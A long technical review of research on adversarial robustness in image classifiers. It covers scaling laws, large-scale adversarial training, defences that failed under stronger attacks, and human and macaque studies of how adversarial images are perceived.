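*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a paper from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, covers a far wider range of sizes. It tested 36 ImageNet classifiers with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks fell into six groups: random shifts in colour, contrast or brightness, two kinds of geometric mask laid over the picture, manipulated objects, common image corruptions, and artistic renditions of the same classes. The study averaged the attack success rate over the six groups and fitted it against data and size separately:

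attack success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(training images)

attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(parameters)

The paper's abstract gives these slopes as falls of 3.2% and 13.4% for each tenfold increase, but the formulas show that these figures are in percentage points. The first line falls from about 36% at 1.2 million images to about 23% at 22 billion.

Even that modest benefit of data may come mostly from model size, because models trained on more images also tended to be larger (correlation 0.59). In a fit that included both factors, a tenfold increase in parameters still reduced attack success by 12.5 points, but a tenfold increase in data reduced it by only 0.46, or two points over the whole range of datasets. The earlier estimate for data is compatible with this one if each tenfold increase in images typically came with a model about 1.6 times as large.

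The joint fit treats all images as equally useful, so it doesn't prove that data are unimportant. The most robust model was the largest DINOv2, which has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained without labels on 142 million carefully selected images. Attacks succeeded against it 10.3% of the time, about half the 20% that the joint fit gives for its size and data. The SigLIP models were slightly less robust, despite being trained on about 155 times as many images from the web. Image selection is a plausible explanation, but DINOv2 also differs from the other models in its training method. CLIP models learn from captioned web images, and among those of the same design, the ones trained on more images were almost always more robust.

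Targeted training could make up for small size. The study further trained ResNet50, an older network with 26 million parameters, on masked images. This network and a mid-sized DINOv2 came closest to human performance on a mask pattern that six people could see through with over 93% accuracy. The training carried over to masks with new shapes but not to masks with new colours.

These trends are weak evidence about robustness to an optimised attack. RobustBench includes one ordinary WideResNet for comparison, which has 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

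### Adversarial training with a billion images

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on optimised attacks against full-size photographs. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) had described 38.6% as the best robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, and the record had risen to about 59.6% before the larger experiment. The 2024 paper's method, AdvXL, raised it to 71.0% with a vision transformer of about a billion parameters, trained on over a billion web images. The largest earlier networks had about 200 million parameters.

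Web images have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL uses a text encoder, a network that turns a caption into a list of numbers. The encoder stays fixed while the image network learns to produce a matching list for each picture, even when an attacker has altered the picture. To classify a new picture, the system compares the picture's list with the lists for the ImageNet class names.

Training such a network with a strong attack throughout would take an enormous amount of compute, so AdvXL divides the work into two stages. In the long first stage, the images are only 112 pixels wide and the attack takes a single step. A much shorter second stage uses images 224 pixels wide and a three-step attack. Wang and colleagues tested the choices on a smaller transformer:

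- Shrinking the images in the first stage cut compute by about 75% and lowered robust accuracy under PGD only from 54.5% to 52.5%.
- Using three attack steps in the first stage instead of one doubled its compute and did not improve robust accuracy.
- Omitting the second stage reduced robust accuracy from 52.5% to 39.3%.

The CIFAR-10 scaling runs used a ten-step attack throughout, so a staged schedule might reduce their compute. But even an eightfold reduction would only lower the estimate of 10^30 operations to about 10^29.

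AdvXL is the best evidence that adversarial training still improves robustness well beyond the scale of the CIFAR-10 runs. It was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks but also resisted ℓ2 attacks, beating the previous best ℓ2 score for networks trained this way by about 14 points. Its 11.4-point gain over the earlier ℓ∞ record can't be credited to scale alone, because the networks also differed in design, type of data and training schedule. The result also can't be compared directly with the CIFAR-10 record, which uses twice the perturbation budget on much smaller images.

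The ImageNet leaderboard does not reflect this progress either. The top AutoAttack score on Bunzel's July 2026 list is 62.1%, from a different model.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Researchers usually report a robust network's accuracy on clean and attacked images, but not the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design. Bunzel made this comparison for all 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards. The table shows how far the robust models' average clean accuracy falls below that of a matching ordinary network and of the best ordinary classifier.

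| Leaderboard | Robust models | Loss against matching network | Loss against best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 points | 12.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 points | 29.5 points |

The middle column is a better estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary classifiers often use better designs and far more data. It is still approximate, because for about half the models Bunzel found no published score for the exact design and used the score of a related design. When only exact matches are counted, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points, and the figures for the other three leaderboards change by half a point or less.

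The averages also include many old networks, and robust models now lose less clean accuracy than they used to. The 2024 CIFAR-10 record holder has 93.7% clean accuracy, 2.3 points below Bunzel's figure for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. Clean and robust accuracy have improved together, even though a given training method may have to sacrifice some of one to gain more of the other.

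Clean accuracy also helps to explain the latest gain on CIFAR-10. An attacker can leave an image unaltered, so a network that withstands every attack on an image must also classify the original correctly. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy therefore gives the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack. This share was 51% for the 2018 network, 78.7% for the 2024 record holder, a WideResNet, and 78.3% for Wu and colleagues' transformer. Since the transformer resists attacks on correctly classified images no better than the WideResNet does, its 1.3-point lead in robust accuracy comes entirely from its higher clean accuracy (95.8%).

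### High scores that fell on retesting

Several teams have reported defences that don't use adversarial training, which would save a great deal of compute. But a measured robustness score is only an upper bound on a model's true robustness, and it can be far too high if the attack used in the test doesn't suit the defence.

One recent defense fed a network several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise added. Extra classifiers made predictions from the network's intermediate layers, and a rule called CrossMax combined these predictions so that no single layer could dominate. The developers reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, close to the record. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with the released code and attacked it at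 8/255 with increasing care.

| Attack | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy of the network without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more computation and a different loss | 11.3% |

CrossMax rescales and sorts the layers' scores, then keeps one of them for each class, which makes the gradient a poor guide to which changes would cause an error. Replacing CrossMax with a plain average gave the attacker a more useful gradient, and the images found that way also fooled the original network. The random noise also made the attack harder, because a change that works against one draw of the noise may fail against the next. Averaging the gradient over many draws gives a direction that works against most of them. The final figures come from only 100 images,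 but the resulting uncertainty is a few points, compared with a drop of 50. On CIFAR-100, the score fell from 47.9% to about 14%.

A simple check could have exposed the weak test. The check retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have a damaging change nearby, then runs the attack. An adequate attack should succeed every time, but the original one succeeded in only 60% of cases. Zhang and colleagues' own attack was also flawed at first, because a programming error let it change images by up to ten times the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

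*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) found the same pattern earlier, when it retested another ensemble whose reported accuracy under attack was 48.4% on CIFAR-10, at less than a third of the usual perturbation budget. Running PGD for 250 steps lowered the accuracy to 10%, and repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%. An attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original reduced it to zero.

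Smaller claims have also failed. MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. With this operation, the 2024 record holder scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would have been the record. An attack that replaced the operation with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients cut this to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's score. The score on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard fell similarly, from 44.78% to 42.25%. Bunzel's comparison still gives 75.28% as the top CIFAR-10 score, although this does not affect its figures for clean accuracy.

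Randomised networks are harder to judge. HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10*, a list of published scores, lists one at 82.6% under AutoAttack. Units in this network compete to respond to the image, and chance helps decide which ones win. The network is not on RobustBench, because Croce and colleagues exclude randomised classifiers. Unless someone retests it with gradients averaged over its random choices, the score is not evidence that it beats the record by nine points.

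More modest claims may be more reliable. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodriguez-Munoz et al.) trained networks to have small gradients on ordinary images instead of attacking them during training. On ImageNet, this method reached 52% robust accuracy, compared with 56% for adversarial training, and used 60% of the compute. Most attacks follow the gradients that this method shrinks, so it is especially important to test it with attacks that don't use gradients.

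Kai Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) is the newest paper to claim an improvement on the 2024 network. It adds a step that classifies images by their distance from typical examples of each class, which raised the network's robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images. Because the added step can switch abruptly between classes, attacks may not get useful gradients from it. Wang therefore attacked two smoother stand-ins for the network and also used Square Attack, which needs no gradients. This is a much better test than AutoAttack alone, but the improvement is only 2.3 points, and MeanSparse's 1.6-point gain on the same network disappeared once others attacked it.

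## Experiments on whether people misclassify attacked images

The label ceiling depends on how often an attack changes what people see in a picture. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people would classify only about 90% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, and concluded that nobody can solve the benchmark. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that a model that agreed with people would score below 100%, but the study is too small to determine how far below.

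### How the estimate of 90.46% arose

The best 2024 network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. Three members of the research team looked at each of these attacked images, chose one of the ten classes, and marked their confidence as low or high. They worked at their own pace over several days, then labelled the original versions in the same way. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

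On average, a person gave the original label for about 1,675 of the 2,629 images, or 64%. Nobody labelled the other 7,371 images, which the network had classified correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of those right:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

GPT-4 gave the original label for 1,160 images, so its score by the same calculation is 85.31%. The attack targeted the network, not GPT-4, so this doesn't mean GPT-4 is more robust than the network.

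Because the 7,371 images are assumed to be classified correctly, someone who guessed at random on the other 2,629 would still score about 76%.

The attack does not cause all of the human errors. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so they classified only 85% to 89% of the originals correctly, depending on whether the 25% is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. These images are harder than most, and the network had misclassified about 632 of them before any attack. The calculation that puts human accuracy at 90.46% on attacked images puts it at 96% to 97% on unaltered ones. The attack therefore accounts for about 6 of the 9.5 points by which human accuracy falls short of 100%.

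### Which images count as invalid

One person's answer may be a slip or a lucky guess, so Bartoldson and colleagues combined the answers of four raters, one of which was GPT-4. They called an attacked image valid if at least two raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 invalid.

For about 280 of the invalid images (39%), the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive, because the attack had added features of another class, such as a bird or a dog. They call the rest ambiguous, because they no longer showed any clear object.

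The 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set. A model that got every valid image right and every invalid one wrong would score 92.7%. This is a better estimate of the label ceiling than 90.46%, which also reflects mistakes individual people made on images that others could recognise.

Bartoldson and colleagues then rescored the network and the average person without the invalid images.

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
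|---|---|---|
| Best 2024 network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The network's score and the human score both rise by about six points, so the gap between them stays at 17 points. The network looks closer to human performance only if people are assumed to score 100%.

### The argument that nobody can solve the benchmark

The argument has four steps:

- Some changes within the 8/255 budget produce a picture that people no longer recognise as the labelled class.
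- The benchmark still accepts only the original label.
- People therefore cannot score 100%, and their limit is about 90%.
- Models face the same limit, which is also where the fitted scaling curve levels off.

There is good evidence that some images change class when attacked. Every rater's accuracy fell by at least 21% between the original and attacked versions of the same images, even though none of them was rushed. The deceptive images are especially strong evidence, because random mistakes would seldom lead most raters to the same wrong class as the network.

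The figure of 90% is much less secure. All three raters belonged to the team and had no special training, although they knew CIFAR-10, and its ten classes are easy to tell apart. If other people were ten percentage points more accurate on the 2,629 images, the estimate would rise by 2.6 points, to about 93%. The team put a sample of the images online as the *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*, which asks visitors to label 25 attacked images and their originals. The quiz could widen the pool of raters, but its opening example shows a horse that turns into a dog, so visitors know what to look for.

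People might also make mistakes on the 7,371 images they never saw. If they misclassified 2% of those, their overall score would fall to 89.0%. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore describe 90.46% as an upper bound on average human performance.

Attacks probably produce more invalid images when the pictures are small. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, an animal's ear may be only two or three pixels wide, so an attacker can hide it with a small change. The share of invalid images could be quite different for full-size photographs, and Bartoldson and colleagues say that other benchmarks need their own studies.

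The attack was also designed to fool one particular network. Against another network, AutoAttack would produce different pictures, so some of the 727 images would stay recognisable and others would become invalid. An attack aimed directly at people would probably find more changes that mislead them, but nobody can calculate gradients through a human brain. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their figures do not measure how people would perform if attacked directly. The human score is therefore an upper bound, like a network's score under a weak attack, because a stronger attack could lower it.

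The weakest step in the argument is the inference from people's errors to a limit on models. Suppose an attacked horse looks like a dog to everyone. A classifier could still label it "horse", unless an attacker could also turn a real photograph of a dog into the same picture. The CIFAR-10 classes seem too far apart for that. A model might detect traces of the horse that people overlook, and it would then be marked correct for disagreeing with them. A perfect score is therefore impossible for a model that classifies images as people do, but not for every classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues sometimes make this narrower claim, writing of networks with human-level robustness, but elsewhere they say that perfect robustness is impossible.

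The match with the fitted limit near 90% adds little support. The fitted limit changes with the formula, and the human study gives 89%, 90.5% or 92.7%, depending on how many mistakes people make on the unseen images and whether individual slips count. Estimates this loose could easily agree by chance. Even if they agree, they describe the same limit only if the best possible networks would fail on the same images as people, which nobody has tested.

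### Removing invalid images from the test

Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping the 727 test images that the attack made invalid. This is simple, and it stops the benchmark from marking a model's answer wrong when people give the same answer. As a general standard, however, it would favour the 2024 network, which got all 727 images wrong and so can only gain from their removal. Suppose another network also scores 73.71% on the full test but gets 200 of the 727 right. It would score 77.3% on the shorter test, compared with 79.49% for the 2024 network.

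A fair comparison would need new human labels for each network, because the attacked images differ for each one. This would be practical for a few record-setting models, since three people did the 2024 labelling in several days alongside their other work, but not for every entry on a leaderboard.

The alternative is to change the rules so that an attacker can produce only valid images, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for more research on this. A pixel budget cannot guarantee valid images. *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) argues that the usual pixel distances are a poor guide to whether two images look alike. A smaller budget would leave fewer invalid images but would also rule out many attacks that fool networks but not people. A better rule would need a reliable model of what people see, which nobody has.

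### Attacks built on ordinary networks

Earlier experiments found much weaker effects on people, mostly because they attacked networks without adversarial training. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by bursts of random black-and-white patterns to limit how long the brain could process them. The participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The attacker tried to fool ten networks at once and could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, four times the CIFAR-10 budget.

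People made more mistakes on the attacked photographs than on the originals. To check whether the attack had only degraded the photographs, Elsayed and colleagues also flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it. This kept its strength and texture but broke its alignment with the photograph. Most participants did worse with the real attack than with the flipped one, including 22 of the 35 who classified cats and dogs and 23 of the 32 who classified broccoli and cabbage.

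Another test used a slightly larger budget of 40/255 and offered participants two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's target more often than chance, which lower image quality alone would not explain.

The attacks generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues used this to argue that the true class had not changed and that their time-limited participants had made real mistakes. The raters of the invalid CIFAR-10 images had unlimited time, so by the same standard their answers were not mistakes, and the attack had changed what the pictures showed.

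*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) looked for effects on people who had no time limit. In each of three experiments, about 390 people compared two altered versions of the same photograph. One version of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", for example, and participants had to say which looked more like a cat. With a budget of only 2/255, people chose the version that the attack predicted 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network that was not used to make the images chose it 85% of the time.

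The human bias grew with the perturbation budget but stayed far too small to change what people called the object. Even at 16/255, people made relatively few mistakes when classifying a single picture. The experiments show that people are slightly sensitive to the same patterns as networks, but not that they misclassify the images.

Veerabadran and colleagues also report a brief-viewing experiment with 38 people. It has the same budget, class pairs and number of participants per pair as the 2018 study, and the two papers share several authors, so it is almost certainly the same experiment and not a replication. The reported rise in errors over the flipped version is 4 to 9 percentage points. Another 50 people classified cats and dogs without a time limit, and got 13.5% wrong with the attack and 8.9% wrong with the flipped version. Some of the original effect may therefore come from the attack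 covering up useful parts of the picture.

The answers offered to participants can also exaggerate the agreement between people and networks. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could anticipate the labels that networks gave to many kinds of misleading image, from television static to 3D objects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found only weak agreement, which fell to near chance after controlling for how the images were selected and which answers were available. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

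### Attacks built on robust networks

The effect on people is far larger when the attack targets a robust network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) attacked photographs using several ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and the others adversarially. They showed the images for 200 milliseconds each to 119 online participants, who chose among nine animal classes.

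Attacks on the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. With attacks on a robust network at an ℓ2 budget of 30, people chose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste probably does not explain the result. People were still harder to mislead than a second robust network, and it typically took about twice the perturbation to disrupt their answers as much.

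A budget of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs, and random noise of size 30 does not stop people from recognising objects. But it is large by the standards of robustness research, because spread evenly it allows a change of about 20/255 in every pixel value, five times the usual ImageNet limit.

An attacker can also fool people by inserting a small object. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that an ℓ2 budget above 20 is enough to do this. If the object changes the values it covers by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 30 covers a patch of 58 by 58 pixels, or 7% of the photograph.

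The size of the changes alone can't explain the result. Gaziv and colleagues also blended photographs with pictures of the target class under the same budget, and this had no effect on people's answers. The robust network's changes were far more effective. The experiment shows that robust networks are good guides to what people notice, but it does not measure people's error rate under a standard benchmark budget.

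The next table converts the budgets to a common scale, the change allowed per value if it is spread evenly.

| Experiment | People | Viewing time | Change per value, out of 255 | Networks attacked | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 | 63 to 71 ms | 32 | Ordinary | 4 to 9 points more errors than with a flipped perturbation |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | About 390 | Unlimited | 2 | Ordinary | 52% chose the predicted picture (chance is 50%) |
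| Gaziv and colleagues | 119 | 200 ms | 20 | Robust | About 90% of answers differed from the original class |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 3 | Unlimited | 8 | Robust | 36% of answers were wrong, against 11% to 15% on the originals |

The last row covers only images that the network had already misclassified, so the error rate in that row is much higher than it would be for the whole test set.

### Recordings from macaque brains

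Attacks can also change the activity of neurons in monkeys. Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. They fitted a robust network to predict how each site would respond, attacked the network, and showed the monkey the resulting images for 100 milliseconds each. They then used the new recordings to improve the network's predictions and repeated the process over six days. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest attacks on the neurons grew 2.7-fold.

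They measured sensitivity as the largest change in response that an attack could cause, relative to how much the response normally varied between photographs. With ℓ2 budgets from 1 to 10, the neural sites were about ten times less sensitive than individual units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two robust networks. The comparison probably makes the brain look more robust than it is, because the attacks on neurons relied on an imperfect model while the attacks on networks used exact gradients.

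At a budget of 10, Guo and colleagues altered images from classes that usually produced a weak response and drove the sites to an average of 310 spikes per second. The classes that produced the strongest response normally drove them to 216.

People can hardly see the smallest of these perturbations. When 50 participants judged whether two images shown in quick succession were identical, they were right 51% of the time at a perturbation budget of 1, compared with 50% for guessing. To explain the contrast, Guo and colleagues suggest that human recognition may be less robust than it seems, or that other parts of the visual system may correct the errors of individual neurons.

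*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) later found strong neural effects in three macaques, more animals than before, with typically about ten recording sites at a time. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues used a robust ResNet-50 to design image changes that would raise the activity of chosen sites while leaving the others alone. They limited the predicted side effects on other activity instead of setting a pixel budget. The images again appeared for 100 milliseconds.

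The typical shift was 2.7 standard deviations of the normal response, and about four standard deviations cover nearly the whole normal range. Unintended shifts were less than half as large. The network predicted stronger and more precise effects than the monkeys showed, so it was an imperfect model of their visual system.

The perturbations looked almost invisible, but the team did not test whether they changed what anyone perceived. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many patterns of neural activity may produce nearly the same perception. If so, even a large change in some neurons need not cause a wrong answer. The recordings weaken the argument that primate vision proves small attacks can be harmless at every stage of processing, but they can't be used to calculate people's robust accuracy.

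### Why attacks on robust networks affect people more

An attacker can fool an ordinary network by making many faint changes to an image that add up in the network's calculations but mean nothing to people. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore most of these changes, as the robust classifier in the earlier example ignored the 100 weak features. To change a robust network's answer, the attacker has to alter stronger evidence, such as outlines and textures, and people rely on much of the same evidence.

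The pictures support this explanation. *MAME* (2025) used three versions of ResNet-50 to make the same kinds of change to images. The changes were clearly visible with the robust version, but often not with an ordinary version or one trained on restyled photographs, particularly when they targeted the network's higher layers. Some attacks in the CIFAR-10 study also gave one animal the recognisable features of another.

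Requiring an attack to fool several networks at once may have a similar effect, because the attack cannot depend on the quirks of any one network. Elsayed and colleagues illustrated this by altering a photograph of a cat so that networks would classify it as a dog. The altered image looked less like a dog as they reduced the number of networks from ten. They showed this with only one picture, which they chose because the cat already looked somewhat like a dog.

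Adversarially training a network with a larger perturbation budget does not always make its attacks more effective on people. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) compared networks trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10, and attacks from the network trained at 3 had the strongest effect for a given perturbation size. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, caution against overinterpreting such results, because an attack can transfer from a network to people when they share only some features, even if their class boundaries differ.

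If attackers have to use features that matter to people to fool robust networks, a larger share of successful attacks should produce invalid images as networks improve. The share was 28% for the best 2024 network. It should be much lower for an ordinary network, which AutoAttack can fool on almost every image without changing what people see. The total number of invalid images could still rise or fall, because fewer attacks succeed against better networks. Repeating the human study with a weaker network and with Wu and colleagues' stronger transformer would show whether the total rises or falls, and whether the 7.3% estimate holds for other networks.

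## Whether more human-like models are more robust

People are more affected by attacks on robust networks than by attacks on ordinary ones, which suggests that adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision. Other measurements show that it makes networks more human-like only in some respects, and robust networks with higher robust accuracy don't clearly agree better with people. In a few studies, training networks to resemble the brain has made them more robust. There is little evidence that size by itself makes a model more human-like.

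### How researchers measure human alignment

Neural prediction tests how well a network's internal activity predicts a brain's. Researchers show the same photographs to a monkey and a network, then fit a linear regression that estimates each neuron's response from the activity in one of the network's layers. The score is the share of the variation in the neuron's responses that the regression explains on new photographs. The neuroscientist Kohitij Kar notes in York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) that networks with high scores are often described as brain-like. But the regression can combine a layer's features in whatever proportions work best, and Prince (2025) points to evidence that a network can therefore predict neurons well even when its features are unlike the brain's.

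Error consistency compares a network's mistakes with a person's. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A person and a network count as agreeing on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, chance produces 68% agreement, so an observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of 0.5. Kappa works poorly when the two differ in accuracy. If the person is right 95% of the time and the network 60%, kappa can't exceed about 0.15, even if the network fails on every image that the person gets wrong.

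Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, propose a measure that avoids this problem. For each pair of classes, such as cars and planes, they find the direction in the network's activity that best separates the two, and do the same for a monkey's neurons. An image's position along that direction shows how car-like or plane-like it appears to the network or the monkey. The score is the correlation between the network's positions and the monkey's for images of the same class, corrected for noise. The measure assumes that the best linear separation is a fair model of how the brain uses its neurons.

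Tests of shape preference use pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with an elephant's skin. The usual score is the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers. A network that answered "cat" 6% of the time, "elephant" 4% and something else 90% would score 60%, although it hardly recognises shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) instead uses an absolute measure, which requires a network to recognise two different objects made from the same local textures in different arrangements. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute the long-held view that convolutional networks rely mainly on texture. They point out that the conflicting-cue test infers what a network relies on from its preferences on hybrid pictures, according to BIFOLD's *New Study Challenges Long-Held Assumption About How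 AI “Sees” Images*.

A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity as a photograph at some stage of a network's processing, even if the two look quite different to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make one by starting from random static and adjusting the pixels until the activity at that stage matches. If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore, people should recognise the same kind of object in both images. A network that fails this test can't be a full account of human recognition, but passing is weak evidence that it is one, because a program that copied its input unchanged would also pass.

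The gradient that an attacker uses can also be drawn as a picture of which pixels would most change the network's answer. Because robust networks ignore most faint cues, their gradients often trace outlines that people recognise, while those of ordinary networks look like static. Researchers call the recognisable ones perceptually aligned gradients. A gradient describes only tiny changes around one photograph, and researchers often judge these pictures by eye. Feather and colleagues warn that many published visualisations also include smoothing, which makes them look more natural and hides differences from human vision.

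Controversial stimuli are images designed to make two networks give different answers with high confidence. People then label the images, and their answers show which network is closer to human judgement. This comparison only ranks the two networks, so the closer one may still match human judgement poorly.

### The correlation across 118 models

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared alignment and robustness across 118 models from Brain-Score, a public library that scores vision models on their similarity to primate vision. Brain-Score listed 434 models, but most of those left out were private, withdrawn or impossible to run. Its 106 benchmarks cover neural recordings, human behaviour and "engineering" tasks, such as recognising distorted images.

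Hoak and colleagues attacked the models with AutoAttack on ImageNet at budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. They chose budgets below the usual 4/255 to spread out the models' scores rather than drive them to zero. They then checked how much of the variation in robust accuracy each type of average score could explain.

| Average score | Most variation explained | Budgets with a significant correlation |
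|---|---|---|
| Neural | 13% | All three |
| Behavioural | 7.1% | 0.25/255 only |
| Engineering | 27% | 0.25/255 and 0.5/255 |

Models' average neural scores explain 13% of the variation in their robustness, a correlation of about 0.36, so they predict robustness poorly. The engineering tasks predicted it best, although most of them measure performance rather than similarity to people.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages did. Two of them measure how well a model predicts responses to texture images in V1 and V2, the first two areas of the cortex that process vision. Three others use pictures with conflicting shape and texture. Behavioural benchmarks, by contrast, often correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger budgets.

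Hoak and colleagues conclude that the best predictors of robustness measure a preference for texture over shape. However, the three conflicting-cue benchmarks they name give higher scores for choosing shape, so the more robust models followed shape more often. Testing 106 benchmarks at three budgets produces 318 correlations, and a few would look notable by chance. But the strongest come from closely related tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

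A correlation across such a mixed collection also can't show what causes what. If a few adversarially trained models are unusual in both robustness and alignment, they can produce a correlation that doesn't hold among the adversarially trained models or among the others.

### What adversarial training changes

Feather and colleagues found this pattern with metamers. Across 26 vision networks, robustness correlated at 0.73 with how well people recognised the metamers, mostly because adversarially trained networks did better than the rest on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not significant. There may still be a modest relationship, but robustness isn't the main reason some of these networks have more recognisable metamers than others.

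The benefit of adversarial training is much clearer. People sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would give about 6% correct. For ten ordinary networks, people recognised the metamers less well at each successive stage and were close to guessing by the last, although the networks classified the metamers as the original objects. Training without labels, or on pictures with altered textures, made little difference at the final stages. All five adversarially trained networks in the first comparison had more recognisable metamers than their ordinary counterparts. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect. People still recognised the late-stage metamers of adversarially trained networks less well than photographs.

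Other networks also recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks better than those of ordinary ones. Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes some quirks specific to a single network. This would also explain why attacks on robust networks carry over to people.

We shouldn't expect adversarial training to remove all such quirks, because it addresses a different error. It uses adversarial examples, which are images with changes that people don't notice but that alter the network's output, to teach the network to keep classifying a slightly altered horse as a horse. A metamer produces the same response in the network as the original image, even though the two often look different to people. Adversarial training doesn't directly teach the network to reject static, so the network's perceptual manifold for "horse" (all the images it classifies as a horse with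 high confidence) may still contain pictures that no person would accept.

On some measures, robust networks match recordings from monkeys better than non-robust networks do. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, adversarially trained versions of two network designs predicted the responses of V1 neurons better than non-robust versions did. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* compared many networks on several kinds of generalisation and found that, of these, only robustness to adversarial attack predicted how well a network matched neural responses to naturalistic images.

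Adversarially trained networks show their clearest advantage when researchers use them to control neurons. In the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and colleagues use a network to design a series of images that should drive a neuron to 11 different firing rates, some far beyond its normal range. They then show the images to a monkey and record the neuron's response. Hundreds of networks predict neural responses equally well, but their ability to control neurons varies widely. Reznik and colleagues cite the work as evidence that adversarially trained networks do better.

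An earlier case study, *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust version. The networks predicted responses in inferior temporal cortex (IT) almost equally well. The researchers then made images with each network and showed them to the same monkey the next day. Firing closely followed the robust network's predictions, much more closely than it followed the ordinary network's.

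Prediction can hide such a difference because some features nearly always occur together in photographs. Suppose a neuron responds to fur, and a network detects both fur and a faint, fine-grained pattern that usually accompanies it. A regression can predict the neuron's response to photographs from either feature. But an image generated from the network by strengthening only the faint pattern will hardly affect the neuron. Consistent with this, *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* reports that networks that fail at control tend to make very fine-grained changes, which are less effective for neurons. Some of these networks could still predict which images from other networks would be effective.

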